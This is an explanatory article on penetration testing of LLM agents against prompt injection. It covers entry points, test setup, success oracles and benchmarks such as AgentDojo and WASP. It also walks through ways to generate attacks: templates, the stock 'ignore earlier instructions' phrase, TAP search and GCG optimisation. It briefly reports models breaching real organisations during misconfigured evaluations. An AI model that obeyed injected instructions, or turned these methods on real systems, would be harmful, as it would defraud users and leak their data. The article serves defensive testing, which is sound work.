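# Penetration and Injection Testing of LLM Agents: User Inputs, Retrieval, Tools and Messages Between Agents

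## What are an agent's entry points, and what does testing them mean?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, chooses and calls software tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. Companies use agents to answer mail, search files, arrange meetings and prepare payments. While doing this, an agent reads text that strangers have written, some of which may contain instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone places hostile instructions where the model will read them, and the agent acts on them.

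Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Testers attack an agent mainly with text. They prepare malicious samples (test inputs that each carry a hostile instruction and aim at a particular harmful action), send them through the channels by which text reaches the model, and record what the agent does. An entry point is any of these channels, such as the user's input box, a retrieved document or a message from another agent.

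### How text becomes an action

Most agents follow the ReAct pattern, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes. The developer's system message gives the model its role and lists the available tools, and the user's task follows. The model then writes out some reasoning and names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result, and the model reads the longer text and chooses again. This repeats until the task is complete or the software reaches a stopping condition.

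At every step the software has to flatten the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A chat template does this by inserting special markers where the system message, the user's request and each tool output begin and end. As Hofer and colleagues point out, nothing in the model's architecture separates these parts except the markers. The same computation handles a request from the user and a request in the body of an email. In their notation, an attacker looks for

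$$x^{*}_{adv} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} P_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid C(x_{fixed}, x_{adv}))$$

Here $x_{fixed}$ stands for the system message, the user's request and the tool definitions, $x_{adv}$ for the attacker's text, $C$ for the step that embeds $x_{adv}$ in $x_{fixed}$, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $y^{*}$ for the output the attacker wants. The model computes a single probability for $y^{*}$ from the combined text. Because $x_{fixed}$ already includes instructions for calling the tools, the attacker's text does not need to supply them.

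Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a database command into a form field and careless software runs it. The software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, although he later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining it four months earlier. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database in a separate slot that the database never executes. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The US standards institute NIST (2025) still describes the two flaws as similar because in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous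 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a repair can enforce the distinction a database engine makes between instructions and data, whereas a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. He expects that developers may never fully remove the flaw from language models.

Developers train models to respect the markers, so that models treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well this distinction holds inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only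 from the markers' effect on the activations. They then used it on a conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user markers. In that last case, the probability of "user" was only 2%.

The style of a passage therefore mattered more than its label. This result comes from one conversation, but Ye and colleagues found similar results in other models. Their measure of confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. In a further experiment, the hostile text imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewording it in a neutral style without changing the argument cut the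 success rate from 61% to 10%, which supports the idea that the confusion helps attacks succeed. The models in these attack experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model may resist an injection because it detects that the text came from a tool, or merely because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. Resistance that depends on wording can fail when the wording changes, and a tester who only replays published attacks cannot tell why the model resisted.

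### Who attacks, and through which channel

*Prompt injection*, a running series of posts by Willison (2025), distinguishes jailbreaking, which tries to defeat the model's own safety filters, from prompt injection, which requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. People often use the two terms interchangeably. The attackers usually differ too, and Hofer and colleagues note that the jailbreaker is typically the user, who wants prohibited content. NIST instead lists jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack, and jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap, for instance when a user overrides the developer's system message to obtain forbidden output.

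The distinction matters when a company buys protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The second request contains nothing objectionable and is an attack only because of who wrote it.

Prompt injection is usually divided into direct and indirect forms. In direct prompt injection, the hostile instructions arrive through the user's own input channel, and NIST identifies the attacker as the primary user, who needs only the ability to send queries. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource that the agent will read during its task, such as a web page or a document, and the user is usually the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it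 against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. They showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works.

Greshake and colleagues also listed ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can publish it and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it by email. The text may be invisible to human readers, sit inside an image, or be a short instruction to fetch a longer one. In one of these routes, a user copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into the chat. This doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection, because the text arrives through the user's input but a third party wrote it. Testers will miss this case if they assume the user is hostile or test only retrieved content.

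### The office assistant and its entry points

One example of an agent is an office assistant that works for one employee of a company. It reads and sends mail from the employee's mailbox, searches the company's shared documents and uses a calendar tool run by an outside vendor. It keeps notes from one session to the next. It cannot move money itself, but it can message a separate payment agent, which reads invoices and makes transfers.

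| Entry point | Who can write to it | Harm that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee, anyone with access to the account, and the author of any text the employee pastes | The assistant discloses files that the employee has no right to see, or sends mail in the employee's name |
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant forwards confidential mail to an outsider or spreads the injection to colleagues |
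| Shared documents | Colleagues, contractors, and the author of any file that someone uploads | The assistant misreports a contract or leaks the contents of other files |
| Memory | The assistant, and through it the author of anything it has read | A false account number for a supplier resurfaces weeks later |
| Calendar tool: description | The vendor, or whoever has taken over the vendor's systems | The assistant adds private information to every calendar request |
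| Calendar tool: output | The vendor, and anyone who can send an invitation | The assistant cancels meetings or reveals where the employee is |
| Messages from the payment agent | The payment agent, and through it the author of any invoice it reads | The assistant approves a fraudulent transfer |

The calendar tool has two rows because it supplies two kinds of text. The model reads the tool's description, which covers what the tool does and how to call it, even if the user never opens the calendar. The output arrives only after a call, and much of it comes from people other than the vendor. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers needed only an email invitation to locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler.

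Memory and messages between agents add to the possible authors of the text an agent reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that enters an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated session weeks later. A compromised agent can also pass hostile instructions to other agents that trust it. In the office, the assistant's messages are an entry point to the payment agent, so an outsider with no contact with the payment agent can try to reach it by writing to the employee. If the assistant relays the request, it arrives in the assistant's words from an internal sender, so a check for suspicious outside mail no longer applies.

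### What the tester can see

Testers also differ in their access to the system. Black-box testers see only its outputs. Grey-box testers also see some traces of execution, such as the log of tool calls, and white-box testers have access to the model's weights and gradients. A company that rents its model from a provider can normally inspect its own logs but not the weights, so its tests are normally grey-box. An outside attacker usually sees less than the company does, and often can't even see the agent's reply.

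More access does not guarantee a stronger attack. Hofer and colleagues compared a white-box method, which uses gradients to choose tokens, with a search method, in which another language model proposes and refines the hostile text. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded in 24.1% of attempts and the search in 45.2%. They attribute the gap to gradient optimisation being unstable under reasonable computing budgets. They call the search black-box, but it receives the tool calls that each attempt triggers, so it would count as grey-box under the definition above. Apart from their access, attackers also differ in what they know about the task. An attacker may know exactly what the user will ask, or may need one text that works across many possible requests.

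### How this differs from ordinary penetration testing

In a conventional web application test, the tester looks for a defect at a particular place and reproduces it, and the developer repairs it. Each of these steps is less certain with agents.

The inputs are natural language, so no finite list can cover all the dangerous ones. David C advises caution towards filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit. A blocked sample shows that the filter recognises that sample and perhaps close variants of it.

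Behaviour also varies between runs. A model commonly draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same email may fail once and succeed an hour later. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues report that their search method succeeds about 5% of the time, and about 30% when at least one of four independent attempts has to succeed. These rounded figures must come from different counts, because four attempts at 5% could break at most 20% of the cases, but they still show that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

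Finally, a system may be vulnerable even when no single component is flawed. Suppose a hostile email leads to a fraudulent transfer. The mailbox delivered a message, as it should, the assistant had permission to write to the payment agent, and the payment agent had permission to pay. Chu describes such harm as arising from a combination of authorised actions, and argues that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Testing the components separately would therefore miss this attack.

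In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and assigned about 66% to the input side of the agent and 4.7% to the action side, which includes tool misuse and code injection. The exact shares depend on the classification. Chu, for example, places prompt injection in the tool layer. Still, a tester relying on published work will probably find far more on getting hostile text into an agent than on what the agent can then do with its tools.

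### The two properties under test

Testing concerns two properties of the system, pre-processing validation and intrusion resistance. Pre-processing validation covers what is done to incoming content before the model acts on it, namely format checks, sanitising, marking untrusted text, and running injection detectors. Intrusion resistance is the system's ability to prevent harm when hostile content does reach the model. The model may prevent the harm by disregarding the instruction, or the surrounding software may prevent it, for example with a payment limit or a confirmation that only a human can give.

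David C gives more weight to resistance. He regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can persuade to use its privileges for them, and he recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. Willison endorses, with reservations, a rule with a similar purpose that Meta published in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The office assistant has all three, so it would need human supervision.

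Validation and resistance require separate tests. Suppose an attacker sends the employee a fraudulent invoice and no money leaves the account. The detector may have removed the email, the model may have read it and carried on with the user's task, or the model may have ordered the payment and the limit blocked it. A tester who records only the bank balance cannot distinguish these outcomes. To test validation, the tester has to look at both what the checks let through and what they wrongly remove, because a filter that discards every invoice stops the attack but makes the assistant useless. To test resistance, the tester switches the detector off, or places the email directly in the model's input, and observes how far the payment gets.

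## How is a test set up, and how does the tester know an attack worked?

To tell these outcomes apart, the tester has to decide before the first run what the user will ask, what the attacker wants, where the hostile text will appear and which record will show whether the harm occurred. Changing any of these changes the test, so a success rate means little unless they are reported with it.

### Permission and isolation

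The agent's owner first gives written permission that lists the systems, accounts and tools the tester may attack and names a person who can stop the test. Getting permission takes more care for an agent than for a website, because an agent's tools often belong to other companies. The company that owns the office assistant can permit attacks on its own mailbox and payment agent, but not on the calendar vendor's servers. The tester either gets the vendor's permission too or replaces the calendar with a copy.

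The whole test environment should be isolated, because a successful attack makes the agent carry out the harmful action. If the agent used a live mailbox, a data-theft test would send real mail to an outsider, and a self-spreading attack could reach colleagues. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacked web agents on sandboxed clones of the code-hosting service GitLab and the forum site Reddit. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used nine isolated websites with invented users and content. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, according to the news agency Anadolu.

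The tester blocks all outgoing connections at the network level except the route to the model's provider, and uses passwords and keys that give no access to real systems. Telling the agent to stay inside the test environment is not enough, since the attacks under test try to override such instructions. Isolation also makes runs comparable, because a live web page may change between them. But a copy may lack some of the real system's protections, such as the bank's fraud checks, so an attack that works in the test might still fail in production.

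### The assumed attacker

Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tool definitions. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The assumption is cautious because such details tend to leak, and a defence that depends on keeping them secret may fail without warning.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an injection works better when it addresses the model, GPT-4o, and its user by name. Using both correct names raised the success rate only slightly, from 45.8% with a neutral form of address to 47.7%. A wrong user name lowered it to 23.2%, so an attacker who is unsure of the name does better to leave it out.

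The tester also has to decide where the attacker can write. Evtimov and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving the attacker control of a whole web page. Someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. In WASP, the attacker can open an issue or post a comment, as any registered user could, but can't change the page layout or edit other people's comments.

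### A complete test case

The table describes one test of the office assistant, in which an outsider tries to reach the payment agent by writing to the employee.

| Element | Choice in this test |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who knows the employee's address and that the assistant can message a payment agent, but cannot see the assistant's replies |
| User task | Summarise this morning's five unread emails |
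| Injection task | Have the payment agent transfer £4,800 to an account the attacker controls |
| Injection point | The body of the third email, which comes from an external address |
| Malicious sample | A message that poses as a notice from the finance department and presents the transfer as urgent |
| Budget | Ten runs with the sample and ten with a harmless email in its place |
| Oracle for the attack | The simulated ledger shows a transfer to that account at the end of the run and showed none at the start |
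| Check of the user task | The summary covers the four genuine emails, and nothing else in the mailbox or ledger has changed |
| Logs | The injection detector's decision, every tool call, and the messages between the two agents |
| Reset | Restore the mailbox, calendar, ledger and both agents' memories from a saved copy |

Before attacking, the tester should confirm that the assistant can do the injection task by giving it as an ordinary request from the employee. Otherwise, the agent can look secure only because the test is broken. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, had GPT-4 draft attackers' instructions and found that about 30% lacked a detail the tool required. For example, an instruction to sell some Bitcoin omitted the currency to sell it for. An agent that stops to ask for the currency has not resisted the attack, so they added the missing details by hand.

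The injection has to go in a field that an outsider can write to and that the agent will read during the task. In a test with doctor reviews, Zhan and colleagues put the hostile text in the body of the review and left the reviewer's name and star rating unchanged. Debenedetti and colleagues found injections most effective near the end of a tool's output, with average success of up to 70% against GPT-4o, so a tester who always puts the injection at the top of a long email will probably underestimate the risk.

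The budget of runs limits what repeated failures can show. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.26$ and $n = 10$ this is about 5%, so ten failures in a row can't rule out an attack that works a quarter of the time. Hofer and colleagues optimised an injection four times for each of 80 pairs of user and injection tasks and ran each resulting text six times, for a total of 1,920 evaluation runs for one method against one model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) instead set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. This makes outputs vary less, but the deployed agent may use a different temperature.

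Finally, each run has to start from the same state. Huang and colleagues clear the browser's stored data and reload the website before every run, and they require that the harm be absent at the start. Without a reset, a transfer left over from one run would count as a success in the next. The assistant might also have saved the hostile request in its notes, in which case later runs would test poisoned memory as well as email.

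### AgentDojo

Few testers build all of this from nothing. AgentDojo, the framework that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, supplies simulated applications, tasks and checks, and lets testers plug in their own agents, attacks and defences. It has four environments:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
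| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car rental) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The framework pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and the last column gives the number of pairs. The user tasks need up to 18 tool calls. The attackers' goals range from sending a generic email to stealing a security code.

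The applications, such as an inbox or a bank account, are simple collections of data objects in the program's memory, filled with invented but realistic contents. The agent's tools are functions that read and change those objects. Some of the contents have placeholders in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it. The framework uses this list to work out which placeholders the agent will encounter, and fills them with the attacker's text. As the agent works on the task, its tool calls change the simulated data. When it stops, two short programs compare the data before and after the run and inspect the agent's final answer. One checks whether the agent solved the user's task, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Both are deterministic, so the same record always gets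 the same verdict.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures from these checks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without any hostile side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it meets the attacker's goal. GPT-4o scored 69%, 50% and 48%, respectively. Command R+ had an attack success rate of about 1%, but it solved only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack. Its attack success rate may be low because it often can't carry out instructions, including the attacker's.

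*AgentDojo* estimates that a single run of all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about US$35, so even a small team could afford to repeat it ten times. The framework has since grown to 949 pairs of user and injection tasks, according to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), so results from different versions are not directly comparable. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, includes extensions that the institute's US counterpart made for a joint exercise in red teaming (attacking a system to test it). The extensions include tasks in which the attacker tries to run code on the agent's machine.

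### Which benchmarks have aged

The attacks that came with AgentDojo are fixed texts from 2024, but testers can replace them and keep the tasks and checks. Hofer and colleagues did this with their automated attacks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers in 2026. The newer AgentDyn addresses limits in AgentDojo's tasks by using longer ones and including third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow. *StepGuard* (2026) used both. Including such instructions helps testers catch a defence that can score well on security by making the agent ignore every instruction in a tool's output. That defence would be useless for an employee who asks the agent to follow the steps in a colleague's document.

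InjecAgent is more limited. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attackers' instructions to make 1,054 fixed cases. The tester assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, shows it the poisoned output and checks what it does next, rather than having it work through a task. GPT-4, run in the ReAct pattern, followed the attacker's instructions in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase told it to disregard earlier instructions. Within months, Debenedetti and colleagues tried InjecAgent's wording on GPT-4o. It succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% for their own message, which posed as a note from the user. The models in InjecAgent date from 2023 and 2024, and its wording is now a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

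In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) cover more entry points, including the user's prompt, tool outputs and memory, across ten scenarios and over 400 tools. Their injections follow five templates, such as a false statement that the task is already complete. They report that the strongest type of attack succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. But their attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit, and the outsider writing to our employee cannot, so the figure doesn't apply to the office.

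WASP has realistic websites and a realistic attacker but also relies on fixed templates. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that these no longer challenge defences, and replaces them with a script that performs the attacker's actions directly, as if the agent had already been hijacked. *MUZZLE* (2026) generated attacks automatically and adapted them to the agent. Its attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs on a shared set of goals, compared with 20% for WASP's template. The comparison favours MUZZLE because its developers chose goals for which they already had a working attack. Even so, it shows that an agent can resist WASP's template and fail against better attacks on the same goals.

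### Three kinds of oracle

The benchmarks also define success differently. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists tests for leaked private data, wrongly chosen tools, and changed product recommendations. To determine whether these outcomes occurred, testers use three main kinds of oracle: a check of the system's state, a match on the agent's tool calls, or a second language model that judges the record.

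The table applies each to the transfer in our test case. The judge here reads only the assistant's final reply to the employee.

| What happened | State check on the ledger | Match on tool calls | Judge of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks for the transfer and the payment limit blocks it | Failure | Success | Depends on what the reply mentions |
| The money leaves and the summary doesn't mention it | Success | Success | Failure |
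| The assistant announces the transfer but never requests it | Failure | Failure | Success |
| The money leaves and comes back before the run ends | Failure, if the check reads only the final balance | Success | Depends on what the reply mentions |

Either verdict on the blocked transfer is defensible, because the payment limit worked but the model obeyed the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues therefore report two rates: an intermediate rate for runs in which the agent starts the attacker's task, and an end-to-end rate for runs in which it finishes. OpenAI's o1 started in 85.7% of cases and finished in 16.7%. Across all the agents they tested, the intermediate rate ranged from 16% to 86% and the end-to-end rate from 0% to 17%. They attribute the gap to the agents not yet being capable enough to complete the attack. This protection disappears as models improve, so a high intermediate rate is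 a cause for concern even when the end-to-end rate is close to zero.

A state check is the best evidence that harm occurred, but it detects only what its author thought to look for. If the assistant leaks a figure by putting it in the address of a web page it opens, the mailbox and ledger look normal, and the check misses the leak unless the bench also records web requests. An all-or-nothing check can also hide partial harm. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. The success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, although Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two. The check would count the attack as a failure even if the agent had emailed the user's data. Separate checks for the booking and the email would avoid this.

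Timing causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harm is still present when the agent stops, and check separately for earlier harm that is gone by then. The end-of-run check suits a changed account setting, which the agent can restore, better than a leaked password, which the recipient may still know after the message is deleted.

Matching tool calls is easy because it requires only a log, and it catches attempts that the system later blocks. Zhan and colleagues count a direct attack as successful when the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. For data theft, the agent must retrieve the data and then send it out. But if the tester compares only the tool's name, a call that fails or carries the wrong account number can still match. Matching also misses attacks in which the agent reaches the same goal with a different tool. ChainFuzzer,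 a program for testing chains of tools, uses a separate check for each kind of dangerous operation.

Testers also need a rule for scoring unreadable output. Zhan and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent breaks the required format or repeats the user's tool call, because these runs show neither that the attack succeeded nor that the agent resisted it. They also report a rate over all outputs, which readers need to see how much the exclusion matters.

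A language model used as a judge can assess things that no simple program can, such as whether a summary of a contract misleads the reader, but its verdicts need checking. Hofer and colleagues compared a GPT-5-mini judge with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge missed none of the successful attacks, but many of the successes it reported had not happened. Only 52.3% of the reported successes against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Accuracy alone would have hidden this problem, because it was higher on GPT-5 (85.9%) than on Qwen3-4B (53.1%). Most attacks on GPT-5 failed, and the judge was usually right about those. The judge saw only the agent's first response and scored its apparent intention to comply, since the purpose was to guide a search for better attacks. Its verdicts would greatly overstate the number of completed attacks.

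Another reason to avoid model judges in this setting, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, is that the judge reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the judge. A judge that sees only the final reply will also miss any attack that the agent doesn't mention. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public attack competition, scores attempts with two judges. For the office assistant, the tester should use the ledger to determine whether money moved and the log to determine who asked for it. A judge is useful for questions that the tester can't settle from either record, provided that a person checks a sample of its verdicts.

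### Standards and guides

Several organisations have published guidance on what such tests should cover. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international standards body, launched AI-STR-04, its standard for runtime security testing of single AI agents, in Geneva on 11 July 2025. Its earlier, broader standard for testing generative AI applications (WDTA, 2024) included agent behaviour among areas such as retrieval and response handling. According to TechIntelPro's *WDTA Unveils AI STR Series for Secure Single AI Agent Testing* (2025), the new standard covers automated testing tools and certification procedures, and pilot certifications had begun in finance and healthcare. The security company Precize describes it as a layered method that examines how an agent behaves while using tools, memory and external data. Because the standard is for single agents, a tester of the office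 system would need further tests for the messages between the assistant and the payment agent.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by a non-profit known for its lists of common web flaws, covers risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. A tester can use it to find gaps in a plan, such as the lack of any test case that touches the assistant's memory. It does not specify how to decide whether an attack worked or how many times to run each test.

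The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives more detail on method in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, written with the OWASP AI Exchange. The guide groups test scenarios into 12 categories of threat. It recommends testing continuously rather than occasionally, and examining the model together with its memory, tools and downstream systems. In one scenario on temporary permissions, the tester raises an agent's role, lowers it again and checks whether the agent can still perform the restricted action. In the office, the assistant might be allowed to approve payments while a manager is on holiday, and the tester would try to get a payment approved after the manager returns.

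Guidance for makers of protective products is at an earlier stage. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO, 2026) has circulated a draft on testing agentic security products, which include gateways between an application and its model. These tests evaluate the filter, so they are more relevant to pre-processing validation than to the agent's own resistance.

### What garak and PyRIT automate

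Two free programs automate much of the repetitive work. Garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model a large set of prepared attacks, called probes, then runs detectors on the replies and reports a failure rate for each kind of probe. It suits a quick first check of a model or chatbot, but detectors that examine only replies can't show whether an agent actually moved money.

PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for building attacks, including conversations over many turns. A dataset supplies the hostile prompts, and an orchestrator sends them to the target and rewrites them when the target refuses. A scorer rates the replies, and a database stores every exchange. Companies can run all of this automatically whenever they change a model or its instructions.

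The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tested the PyRIT toolkit against the alliance's own guide, with GPT-4 among the targets. It found PyRIT useful for automated conversations, scoring and logging, but PyRIT has no official library of attacks, so users have to assemble their own. A more serious limitation for testing agents is that PyRIT does not model the agent's state, its permissions or the execution of tools. To test role escalation, PyRIT puts the role into the prompt and asks another language model to score the reply. A positive result shows that the model accepted the role, but not whether the permission system would have allowed the action.

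PyRIT accepts new targets and scoring methods. To test the office assistant, the company would connect PyRIT to the complete assistant in the isolated copy of the office, write a scorer that reads the simulated ledger after each run, and add a script that restores both agents' memories before the next run.

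## How are malicious samples generated?

PyRIT and AgentDojo can deliver a malicious sample and record the result, but someone still has to write it. A sample combines an injection task, such as a transfer of £4,800, with wording meant to make the agent carry it out. The wording is the hard part, and testers get it from five main sources. The times for search and gradient optimisation in the table come from Hofer and colleagues. The figures for a trained attacker are estimates for one recent system, from Damianakis and Psounis (2026) in *AUTOPI*.

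| Source | Access needed | Cost | Text produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A place to write | One agent run per sample | A stock frame around the injection task |
| Human testers | Usually the agent's replies | Skilled labour | Readable, often specific to the target |
| Search by a language model | The agent's replies and tool calls | About 0.6 hours per injection | Readable, often posing as an order or a document |
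| Gradient optimisation | The model's weights | About 1.5 hours per injection on one GPU | Mostly meaningless characters around a readable instruction |
| Trained attacker | The outcome of tens of thousands of training runs | At least 78 GPU-hours of training, then about 2 GPU-seconds per attempt | Readable, often one pattern repeated |

### Templates and human testers

A template is a fixed text with a gap for the injection task. The tester fills the gap, places the text at the injection point and runs the agent once. This takes little work or compute, and because the wording never changes, a company can use templates to compare successive versions of its agent.

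The attack success rate depends heavily on which template the tester picks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran five published templates on 420 AgentDojo cases against the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Two never succeeded, and the other three succeeded in 27% to 33% of cases. On Agent Security Bench, a bare instruction hijacked the same model 31.5% of the time, while a template that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded only 4.75% of the time. A tester who tried only that template would have concluded that the model was fairly safe. Developers have probably trained their models to resist the phrase because it has circulated since 2022.

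Templates also transfer poorly between settings. Damianakis and Psounis tested AgentDojo's own attack message, which poses as an important note from the user, against Qwen3.6-35B. It succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios and in none of the 41 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

Human testers can notice what a particular agent responds to and invent a new approach. OpenAI reports thousands of hours of human testing for prompt injection, and competitions such as the Arena collect attacks from many people at once. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacks people write against a live defence disguise the source of their text, obscure its wording and apply social pressure far more often than those in the curated collections. But human attacks cluster around familiar ideas, and a company can't repeat thousands of hours of work every time it changes its agent.

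### The optimisation problem

Automated methods treat the wording as something to optimise. The formula in the first section covers a single task, where the attacker looks for the text that makes one desired output most probable. A universal attack has to do this with one text for many tasks:

$$x^{*}_{adv} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_{\theta}(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x^{(i)}_{fixed}, x_{adv}))$$

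Each of the $k$ training cases has its own surrounding text $x^{(i)}_{fixed}$ and its own desired output $y^{*(i)}$, but they all share the attacker's text $x_{adv}$. Setting $k=1$ gives the single-task problem. In practice, Hofer and colleagues optimise a prefix and a suffix that can be placed around any injection task.

The universal version suits an outsider who writes to the office assistant, because the outsider doesn't know whether the employee will ask for a summary, a reply or a search. The single-task version suits a tester who wants to find the worst outcome in one known situation.

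The formula adds up probabilities, so a text that always works on half the tasks scores the same as one that works half the time on all of them. The methods below optimise substitutes for this sum. Gradient optimisation minimises an average loss, which heavily penalises any task where the desired output is very unlikely. Search by a language model uses a judge's scores instead of calculating the probability.

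### TAP: search by an attacking model

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) was first a method for jailbreaking chatbots. Hofer and colleagues adapted it to injections. It uses three language models: an attacker that writes samples, an evaluator that scores them, and the target agent. The search runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts three separate lines of attack, so that the search does not depend on a single first idea.
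2. For each line, it writes three new versions of the injection.
3. The software places each version in the email or document and runs the target.
4. The evaluator reads the agent's first response and scores its apparent willingness to follow the injection from 1 to 10.
5. The software keeps the eight best versions and discards the rest.
6. The attacker receives the scores, the agent's replies and any tool calls, and writes the next versions. The search stops when a score passes a set threshold or after five levels.

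The graded score matters because most early attempts fail, and a pass/fail score would rate those failures equally. The evaluator instead scores an attempt higher if the agent hesitated than if it ignored the text. However, these scores are unreliable, as the evaluator's many false alarms on Qwen3-4B show, so the search sometimes pursues versions that do not work.

The successful texts fell into two groups. Coercive texts are meant to override the user's task, for example with a fake system alert. They often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 belonged to the second group, which makes the harmful action look like part of the user's task. One resembled the payment section of a bill that the user had asked the agent to read. GPT-5's output included a warning that the account number looked unusual and a request for confirmation,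 but its plan still contained the attacker's details. Another injection presented deleting a file as a required step before creating a calendar entry.

For the office assistant, a test set of fake system alerts would therefore miss the more dangerous samples. The payment agent has to read bank details in invoices, so a fraudulent invoice contains nothing unusual for its task.

The attacking model can also refuse to cooperate. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of searches ended in an empty text or a written refusal. Sometimes the attacker produced a correctly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer et al. reduced the failures to about 23% by presenting the work as a security assessment and giving refusals the lowest scores. He et al. used attacking models whose refusal behaviour others had removed. Testers should still read a sample of the generated texts,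 or they may mistake the attacker's refusals for the target's resistance.

### GCG: gradient optimisation

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works on tokens rather than on ideas. It needs the target's weights, because it calculates how a change to each token would affect the probability of the desired output. Hofer and colleagues ran it in these steps:

1. A language model turns the injection task into a sentence in which the agent agrees to do it. This sentence becomes the desired output $y^{*}$.
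2. The software places 15 adjustable tokens before the injection task and 15 after it. The task itself stays fixed.
3. It calculates the loss, $-\log P_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid C(x_{fixed}, x_{adv}))$, which falls as the agreement becomes more probable.
4. The gradient of the loss estimates which token replacements would lower it.
5. The software tries 256 candidate replacements, measures the real loss for each and keeps the best.
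6. It repeats this for 800 steps, which makes about 205,000 candidates for one injection.

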